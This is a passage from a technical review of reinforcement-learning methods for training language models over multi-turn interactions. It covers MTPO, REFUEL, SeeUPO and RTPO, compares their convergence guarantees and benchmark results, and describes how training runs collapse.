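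With Gemini Ultra as judge, the advantage was larger for the larger model. Multi-turn RLHF beat RLHF with turn-level judgments in 54.8% of comparisons with 770 million parameters and 82.0% with 3 billion. MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF in 71.2% and 86.1%, respectively. For the smaller model, replacing the learned reward with a preference game helped more than judging whole conversations did. Because Gemini Ultra had also labelled the training data, these figures measure how well the teacher learned Gemini Ultra's preferences, not how much a real student would learn.

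The Car Dealer task from *LMRL Gym* has a known reward, the sale price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 using only preferences generated from prices during training. When trained on a fixed preference dataset instead, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2, with margins of error of 0.3. RLHF's lower score is surprising because the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which should have suited it. Lang and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model.

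### Preferences at every turn

By contrast, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, define a game in which a judge compares the two conversations so far after every turn, and each player tries to maximise the sum of its win rates. They argue that this feedback shows which steps were wrong and rewards early steps that lay a good foundation. Their Q-function takes a history and a message from each of the two conversations, and they estimate it from sampled outcomes without a critic.

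The sum of win rates across turns includes later turns, but a misjudgement at an early turn still affects the total. Suppose a clarifying question wins 20% of comparisons at the first turn and the resulting conversation wins 70% at the second. The question loses with a total of 0.9 against the opponent's 1.1 (0.8 + 0.3), even though it leads to the better finished conversation. Step-by-step feedback is therefore safer for a mathematical proof, where a judge can check each step, than for a conversation whose early turns make sense only later.

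Wu and colleagues also use optimistic updates, like the optimistic mirror descent described earlier. They prove that, to come within ε of an equilibrium, their algorithm needs a number of policy updates proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for earlier methods, including MTPO. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many updates, rather than a hundred times as many.

### REFUEL: two futures from the same history

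MTPO has to train and store a critic as well as the policy, which takes a lot of memory when both networks have billions of parameters. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) left PPO out of their experiments in *Regressing the Relative Future* for this reason. Their method, REFUEL, assigns credit to individual turns without a critic by running each conversation twice from a shared point.

The current policy π_t conducts a conversation up to a randomly chosen turn. It writes two different messages there, a and a′, and finishes the conversation after each. A reward model scores the finished conversations as r and r′. Training then minimises

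$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid s)}{\pi_t(a'\mid s)} - (r-r')\right)^2\right]$$

With a KL penalty for moving away from π_t, the difference between the best new policy's log-ratios for two messages exactly equals the difference between their Q-values. That difference is unknown, but r − r′ equals it on average, and minimizing squared error fits that average. In the risky–safe example, r − r′ is +3 in 60% of pairs and −7 in the rest, which averages to the correct value of −1.

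The loss resembles the paired form of TBRM, but it contains log-ratios for only one turn. Everything after that turn affects the loss only through the sampled reward, so the double-sampling problem does not arise. The drawbacks are noise, because each message gets only one sampled continuation, and the need for a user or simulator that can continue the same conversation twice.

Gao and colleagues prove that one of the policies from T rounds comes close to any comparison policy π\*:

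$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \le O\left(H\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s C_a\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here ε is the average squared error of the regression, and C_s and C_a measure how much more often π\* visits some history or writes some message, respectively, than the training policies do. More rounds do not reduce the second term. The theorem also assumes that training starts from a uniformly random policy, but developers start from a pretrained model.

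In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked for up to five turns with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which played the user. REFUEL uses the same regression loss as REBEL, a single-turn method, so comparing them can separate two effects. The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model, averaged over the five turns, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Source of the earlier turns | Training on the last turn only | Training on any turn |
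|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Current policy | 54.2 | 56.6 |

Training the policy on its own conversations and rewarding the long-term outcome each raised the win rate by two to three percentage points, and the effects were roughly additive. Neither effect is large compared with the sampling error, which is about two points at a single turn with 500 test conversations. REFUEL's win rate was lower than that of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at the first turn (55.2% versus 70.4%) but higher at the fifth (58.6% versus 55.4%).

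In a second experiment, the user's questions came from a dataset and did not depend on the model's answers. On the UltraInteract dataset, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons with the starting model. A method that trained on any turn but took the earlier turns from the dataset won only 34.4%, so the source of the earlier turns can matter far more than it did with the simulated user.

### Single-turn training with a learned Q-function

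Developers often lack a reliable simulator and can't ask a customer to reply twice. The method in *Iterative Policy Optimization* learns from logged conversations instead. After each deployment, it fits a Q-function to the discounted reward that followed each recorded message. It then runs single-turn GRPO with the Q-function in place of the reward model. GRPO samples several possible next messages and the Q-function scores them, so nobody has to play out the rest of the conversation. The method did better than KTO in five of six negotiation settings. These experiments used negotiated outcomes as rewards, but a reward model trained on preferences between conversations could supply the rewards instead.

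The policy improvement theorem justifies this. The critic estimates each message's Q-value, which is the expected return if the old policy writes all later messages. If the new policy's messages have at least as high an average Q-value as the old policy's in every state, then the new policy is at least as good over the whole conversation.

The theorem needs the true Q-function. If the learned one is off by at most ε_Q, and GRPO falls short of the best achievable score by δ, the guarantee becomes

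$$V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}} \;\ge\; \frac{\beta K - \delta - 2\varepsilon_Q}{1-\gamma}$$

where V_new and V_old are the two policies' values at the start of the conversation, and K is the average KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. The critic's error counts twice because the critic may overrate the new policy's messages and underrate the old one's. The experiments used γ = 0.9 and no KL penalty, so an error of 0.02 allows the true value to fall by as much as 0.4. Without the penalty, the bound limits the damage but never guarantees an improvement unless both errors are zero. A Q-function is also reliable only for the kinds of message in its logs, and GRPO will favour unfamiliar messages that it overrates.

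Despite the errors, training raised the discounted reward, averaged over the six settings, from 0.47 to 0.62. GRPO that treated each turn as a separate problem reached 0.56, so a large part of the gain did not require assigning credit across turns. The two methods scored almost the same in the price negotiation, at 0.55 and 0.54, but differed more in the division of books, hats and balls, at 0.70 and 0.58.

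Other critics did worse. PPO with a learned value estimate averaged 0.47, no better than the untrained agent. ArCHer, an actor-critic method whose critic uses bootstrapping, averaged 0.55. It averaged 0.49 when its critic had the same architecture as the successful Q-function, so architecture does not explain the difference. ArCHer also updates its policy differently, so the comparison does not show that bootstrapping caused its lower scores.

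### Implicit rewards for turns

*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ITPO, which computes a reward for each turn from log-ratios, the quantity known in DPO as an implicit reward. ITPO trains a second copy of the model so that its total log-ratio over a conversation predicts the final outcome score. Each turn's reward is the sum of the log-ratios within that turn. The training data contain a score for each conversation rather than preference pairs.

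The scale of these rewards drifts during training, which gives a critic a moving target. A normalised version, Norm-ITPO, uses them only to divide the real outcome score among the turns:

$$\text{reward of turn } k = R\,\frac{e^{u_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\eta}}$$

where u_k is the turn's implicit reward, R is the outcome score and η is a temperature. For three turns with implicit rewards of 2, 0 and 1, a temperature of 1 and an outcome of 0.8, the turns receive 0.53, 0.07 and 0.20. A very low temperature gives all the credit to one turn, and a very high one divides it equally.

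Wang and colleagues interpret log-ratios as gains in value, following work on single responses. When users are unpredictable, the luck term returns and this interpretation is no longer exact, so the method needs empirical support. They tracked 400 fixed conversations throughout training and compared the ranking of rewards at each step with the average ranking over the last 70 steps. Rankings of turns settled quickly, while rankings of tokens took much longer. Separate runs of ITPO and Norm-ITPO also ranked turns similarly. A stable ranking can still be wrong, so three experts marked the best and worst turn in 32 conversations. ITPO matched 47 of these 64 labels, Norm-ITPO matched 48, and Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58, compared with 16 expected by chance.

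They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three tasks with simulated users. The table gives accuracy for mathematics tutoring, overlap with a target document for writing, and a diagnosis score for medical advice. Methods without a critic use group-relative advantages.

| Source of credit | Critic | Tutoring | Writing | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome, shared by all turns | No | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
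| Implicit rewards for tokens | No | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| ITPO | No | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | No | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |
| Final outcome | Yes | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | Yes | 27.2 | 45.2 | 62.4 |

Turn-level rewards helped most in writing. Adding a critic to Norm-ITPO lowered two of the three scores and barely changed the third. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning expected outcomes when users vary so much. ITPO avoids the critic but still has to train another network, the copy that provides the implicit rewards.

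### Fitting values to preferences offline

When all the data are fixed in advance, the usual approach is to fit a reward model for each step to the comparisons and then run Q-learning on those rewards. In *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, Kang and Oh (2026) point out that comparisons of trajectories make the reward model accurate about differences in total reward between trajectories, but Q-learning relies on the reward at each step.

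Their method, PVO, therefore asks less of the reward model. Any value function implies a reward for each step, Q(s,a) − γV(s′). PVO adds these up over a trajectory τ to get a total R_Q(τ), and matches the difference between two trajectories to the difference predicted by the reward model r̂:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R_Q(\tau_1) - R_Q(\tau_2) - \hat r(\tau_1) + \hat r(\tau_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

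If the reward model assigns a reward of 2 to the first step when it belongs to the second, the loss does not change. Ordinary Q-learning would pass the mistake on to earlier states. But errors in the value function can also cancel within a trajectory, so the data must contain enough different trajectories to expose them.

Kang and Oh prove that the numbers of comparisons and trajectories needed to come within ε of the best policy grow as 1/ε². The theorem requires data that cover the trajectories of every policy the method might choose. It also uses a learned model of what follows each action to compute the average next value, which a single observation cannot provide. The practical version uses the recorded next state instead and performed about as well as a version with the learned model.

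The experiments used simulated robot arms, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons of 25-step segments for each of eight tasks. On recordings from agents in training, PVO succeeded 67.6% of the time on average, compared with 56.3% for implicit Q-learning, the method behind ILQL, with the same kind of reward model. On data that mixed expert and random behaviour, the rates were 70.5% and 62.8%. The two methods use the same networks and expectile loss, so the new loss probably caused the difference. It also improved two other algorithms. Kang and Oh hypothesize that the new loss stops errors in the reward model from spreading through bootstrapping. They did not test PVO on language models, and a person's replies are much harder to predict than the movements of a simulated arm.

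## Policy-gradient training over several turns: what is proved and what collapses

Most developers who train agents use policy gradients, which make the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. Like DPO, these methods change the policy's probabilities directly, but they weight each change by an estimated advantage, which may come from a learned value function. In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) analysed four widely used methods, PPO, RLOO, GRPO and GSPO, and argued that none of them both needs little compute and is guaranteed to converge when an interaction has several turns.

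### The clipped update and the critic

The simplest policy gradient, REINFORCE, changes the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

where Â is the estimated advantage. The formula holds only for actions sampled from the current policy. As *UP* (2026), a paper on exploration and stability, points out, developers therefore have to discard each batch of attempts after one update. This is expensive when an attempt involves many tool calls.

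PPO gets several updates from each batch. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio ρ between the action's probability under the current policy and its probability under the older policy that sampled it, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big]$$

Clipping replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest end of the range. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the older policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. Raising the probability above 0.12 brings no further gain when the advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 0.08 when the advantage is negative. When a token has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum leaves the full incentive to move it back.

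The advantages in PPO come from a critic V, through a formula called generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each δ measures how much better one step turned out than the critic predicted. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only one step and relies on bootstrapping, while with λ close to 1 it relies mostly on observed rewards. Hu and colleagues prove that the average error of this estimate is at most (1 + γ − 2γλ)/(1 − γλ) times the critic's largest error, a factor that never exceeds 2.

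### Advantages without a critic

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, PPO with its critic needed 16 GPUs, while the methods without one needed 8. Those methods use group-relative advantages instead:

- **RLOO** samples several attempts at the same task, subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each reward, and applies plain REINFORCE.
- **GRPO** subtracts the average of the whole group, divides by the group's standard deviation, and puts the result into PPO's clipped objective. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.
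- **GSPO** does the same but clips whole responses, using the average ratio per token:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

If each token of a 100-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes 2.7 times as likely, but s is only 1.01.

### What the proofs cover

*Monotonic improvement* means that no update lowers the policy's expected reward. *Global convergence* means that the expected reward approaches the maximum any policy can achieve. A policy can improve monotonically and still stall below that maximum.

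Hu and colleagues rely on a theorem about *mirror learning*, a framework in which each update maximises the average advantage minus a penalty for changing the policy. The penalty must never be negative, and both it and its gradient must be zero where the policy is unchanged. Both guarantees follow if the advantages are also exact and every update reaches its maximum. PPO fits this framework because clipping acts as such a penalty. The table gives their conclusions.

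| Method | Source of advantage | Update | Guarantee for one turn | Guarantee for several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | Clipped by token | With a perfect critic | With a perfect critic |
| RLOO | Group | Unclipped | Without discounting | No |
| GRPO | Group | Clipped by token | No | No |
| GSPO | Group | Clipped by response | Without division by the standard deviation | No |

PPO's guarantee assumes a perfect critic, which no real critic is. Hu and colleagues seem too harsh on RLOO. They deny it a multi-turn guarantee partly because they consider undiscounted rewards hard to arrange over several turns. But their theorem covers any undiscounted interaction of limited length, including one where the agent earns a single reward at the end. A different weakness of the proof is that it treats a small gradient step as if it found the best policy for the current values.

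### How a group average misjudges later turns

Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts, but in 90% of those with a good first turn. In one attempt, the first turn is good and the second completes the task. The first turn raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, so it should get a credit of 0.4, and the second should get the remaining 0.1. A group-relative method instead subtracts the overall average of 0.5 from the reward of 1 and gives both turns a credit of 0.5.

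If the second turn fails instead, it receives −0.5, although −0.9 would be correct. After a good start, the second turn therefore always gets 0.4 too much. In general, the bias is V(s_t) − V(s_0), the value of the current state minus the value of the starting state.

This bias does not change the average REINFORCE update. It is the same for every action in a state, and because the probabilities of those actions must add up to 1, a push to raise them all equally cancels out. The bias does add noise to individual updates. In the example, the average squared credit for the second turn is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the correct credits.

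Hu and colleagues argue that clipping prevents this cancellation, because the limit it sets depends on the sign of the advantage. In their example, a state is worth 10 more than the start. A good action in that state has a true advantage of 2 and a bad one has −5, but using the group average changes these to 12 and 5. PPO would lower the bad action's probability by up to 20% with the true advantage, but with the biased one, the clipped term for that action is highest when its probability rises by 20%.

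But the example treats the bad action in isolation. If both actions start at 50%, raising the good one brings the larger gain, and both the true and the biased advantages move the good action to 60% and the bad one to 40%. If the good action starts at 10%, the true advantages raise it to 28% and the biased ones only to 12%, so with biased advantages the policy learns more slowly but doesn't get worse.

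The formal proof has a related gap. In the proof, the penalty can be negative, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but only because the penalty includes the bias. The bias is the same for every candidate policy, so it cannot affect which one is best, and leaving it out restores the conditions. The proof therefore does not show that combining group averages with clipping is unsafe under ideal conditions. Noise and slow learning are still good reasons to want more accurate credit for each turn.

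### Updating the last turn first

SeeUPO, the method Hu and colleagues propose, treats each turn as a separate decision and updates the turns in reverse order. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. It can guess at once, which works 55% of the time, or read the file and then choose between two fixes, which works 50% of the time. Guessing is initially the better first move. SeeUPO trains the second turn first, which might raise the chance of choosing the right fix to 60%. The update of the first turn then favours reading the file. A method that updated both turns at once would begin by shifting towards guessing.

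SeeUPO does this without collecting new attempts. It reweights the old ones by how much more likely the updated policy is to repeat their later turns:

$$M_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\,M_{t+1}, \qquad M_{T+1} = R - \bar R$$

Here R is the attempt's reward, R̄ is the group average, and M_{t+1} replaces the advantage in the update for turn t. In the example, attempts with the right fix are weighted by 1.2 and those with the wrong fix by 0.8. The last turn still receives R − R̄, so SeeUPO does not remove the bias described above. In the earlier two-turn example, the second turn would still get 0.5.

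The proof of global convergence works backwards from the last turn. Once that turn is optimal after every possible history, the turn before it has a fixed target, and so on to the first. The proof assumes exact advantages and a separate policy for each turn. It also assumes that the task and the agent's own actions determine everything that happens, which suits repeatable tools but not unpredictable users. Multi-turn DPO needs the same determinism to avoid bias. In practice, all the turns share one network, so training the last turn also changes the others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a large network can behave differently enough from turn to turn to approximate separate policies.

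### SeeUPO's results

Hu and colleagues tested the methods on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by calling simulated apps' APIs, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a test of tool calling. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over four attempts per task.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B, AppWorld | Qwen2.5-14B, BFCL | Qwen3-14B, AppWorld | Qwen3-14B, BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8 | 25.5 | 20.2 | 40.3 |
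| PPO | 40.8 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 43.8 |
| GRPO | 35.5 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| GSPO | 24.1 | 50.8 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| SeeUPO | 50.9 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 58.0 |

GRPO and GSPO collapsed when training Qwen2.5 on AppWorld. SeeUPO remained stable in all four settings, but its training steps took about 1.5 times as long as those of the other methods.

These are large gains, but the researchers ran the baselines themselves, on only two benchmarks and with at most 10 steps per attempt. They also gave every method the same clipping range of 0.2, which left GSPO almost unclipped. GSPO's ratio is an average over tokens, so a 100-token response would have to become about 80 million times as likely before clipping took effect.

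In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned each method separately, mostly on Qwen3-4B, and reached a different conclusion about GSPO. GSPO, which clips by response, improved steadily, while training collapsed with methods that let tokens outside the clipping range keep influencing the update. Narrowing GSPO's clipping range raised success on the household tasks of ALFWorld by 3.4 points, but narrowing it further lowered success by 9.9 points.

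Preparation mattered even more. Before the methods were compared, an initial imitation phase improved GRPO on ALFWorld by 20.7 points, a penalty for badly formatted output improved it by another 7.3, and a KL penalty improved it by 18.1.

Hu and colleagues' tests of SeeUPO variants also give little support to the idea that the convergence theory explains its gains. On AppWorld with Qwen3, updating the turns in reverse order scored 63.6%, natural order 56.1% and random order 33.3%. Reverse order beating natural order fits the theory, but natural order still beat GRPO by 16 points despite having no guarantee of global convergence. Leaving the advantages unscaled, which the theory permits, scored only 39.9%. Dividing them by each group's standard deviation, which Hu and colleagues say breaks the guarantee, scored 62.4%.

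### Mismatched context and stale data

*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces instability to the way developers flatten a whole interaction into one long text, and identifies three problems with this.

The first is a mismatch of context. During sampling, the agent often sees a shortened or summarised history, but training recomputes the token probabilities from the full one. If a token had a probability of 0.50 given the summary and has 0.40 given the full history, its ratio is 0.8 before any update, which is already at the lower edge of the clipping range when ε = 0.2.

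Credit is the second problem. They split the credit that an attempt gives to one of its turns into three parts:

$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{R - Q(s,a)}_{\text{later luck}} + \underbrace{Q(s,a) - V(s)}_{\text{advantage}} + \underbrace{V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{earlier turns}}$$

In the successful two-turn attempt, each turn receives 0.5. The first turn's real advantage is 0.4, and the other 0.1 is for what happened later. The second turn's real advantage is 0.1, and the other 0.4 belongs to the first turn.

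The third problem is stale data. When many attempts run in parallel, the short ones finish first and update the policy while older versions of it are still producing the long ones. Clipping each token's probability ratio cannot fully correct for this. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, no single ratio reaches the limit, but the whole attempt is about 21,000 times as likely as when the agent produced it.

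Their method, RTPO, records the exact context the agent saw. It also works backward from the last turn, restoring a saved copy of the environment at each turn and sampling several new continuations with the updated policy. All the continuations start from the same state, so the contribution of earlier turns cancels. Like REFUEL, RTPO needs an environment that developers can reset. *Iterative Policy Optimization* also compares several messages after the same history, but it doesn't need resets because it scores the messages with a learned Q-function.

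With Qwen3-8B, the average score on eight tests of mathematics and question answering was 53.7% for GRPO, 57.7% for SeeUPO and 61.7% for RTPO. SeeUPO therefore led GRPO by 4 points when other researchers tested it, compared with 18 points in the original SeeUPO experiments, which used Qwen3-14B and different tasks.

In another experiment, every method had the full history during sampling. SeeUPO's average on four mathematics tests rose from 48.8% to 76.3%, and RTPO's rose from 53.4% to 79.1%. Some of this rise must come from the extra information available to the agent. Still, changing the context made a far larger difference than changing how the methods assign credit.

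### When sampling and training software disagree

Even in an identical context, a token can have different probabilities during generation and training, because developers usually generate text with one program and compute updates with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the discrepancy comes from differences in numerical precision and in the order of calculations. Data that should be on-policy are then slightly off-policy. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process it.

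These small differences can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary training with a version in which the two programs agreed exactly, and found that the mismatch alone could trigger collapse. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), the mismatch also grows during training, along with the noise in the gradient.

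Restraining the update may matter more than correcting the ratios. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) argues that stability comes from this restraint rather than from the correction for older data. In its experiments, a method with neither ratios nor clipping was stable only with a strong KL penalty.

### How training runs collapse

The average reward can keep rising after a training run has begun to fail. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, a study of small Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO to answer questions using a search engine. In one run, the likelihood of correct answers was flat at first, then declined from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward fell.

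This is the likelihood displacement seen in DPO, and poor credit assignment across turns makes it worse. Many failed attempts began with a good search. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of failed attempts retrieved the same documents as the first search in a successful one. GRPO lowers the probability of every action in a failed attempt, so it also penalised these good searches. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when an action loses likelihood, and only to the tokens responsible. Training became stable, and results on seven benchmarks improved over plain GRPO by 45% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

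They describe PPO as comparatively stable on such tasks, but a critic does not protect against badly chosen rewards. In *C3* (2026), a study of credit for individual steps, the success rate of PPO with step-level rewards on WebShop's shopping tasks fell from 69.0% to 11.2% late in training. The agent searched about as often as before, but its final reasoning became repetitive and continued until it hit the length limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns that poorly matched rewards for each turn can make a tool-using agent up to 14 points worse.

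Some collapses affect the format of the output more than the underlying ability. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small Qwen models on 300 multi-turn tool tasks. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, began to put fragments of tool-call markers into ordinary replies. Eventually it wrote little except a marker that opens a tool call, immediately followed by the marker that ends its turn. The trained model did relatively well when tested in a different format, which suggests that it had not lost the skill itself. Imitation training beforehand prevented the collapse in this model but only delayed it in some runs of the other. Alternating imitation with reinforcement learning also helped, but worsened results on unfamiliar formats and content.

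### Warning signs

Developers often monitor the policy's entropy, but either a rise or a fall can signal trouble. Deng and colleagues saw entropy surge before collapse. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents over more than 75 turns, reports that entropy fell too early, and a single overconfident choice near the start could determine the course of the whole search.

Entropy can also look healthy while the agent's reasoning stops responding to the task. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this *template collapse*. They split the total variety of the reasoning Z into two parts:

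$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

Entropy measures usually track H(Z | X), the variety in the reasoning Z among responses to the same input X. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. An agent that picks generic plans at random has high variety for each input but almost no mutual information.

The mutual information is estimated by checking which prompt in a batch makes each piece of reasoning most likely. With 64 prompts, this picks the right one only 1.6% of the time if the reasoning ignores the input. Across the experiments, one such measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14, so the measure is a better warning sign than entropy but still a modest predictor.

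Their explanation starts with prompts on which all attempts earn nearly the same reward. If eight attempts all fail, every group-relative advantage is zero, so only the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still change the policy. These terms act on every response in the same way, whatever the prompt, and gradually erase the differences between responses to different prompts. Training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards kept the reasoning dependent on the input and improved performance. For the same reason, *What Broke & Why* warns against taking a near-zero loss as a sign that training has finished.

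When training statistics indicate that entropy has collapsed, *Long-MDR* automatically returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus. It does not apply the larger bonus from the start, because early training already explores enough and more pressure to explore would interfere with learning from successes.
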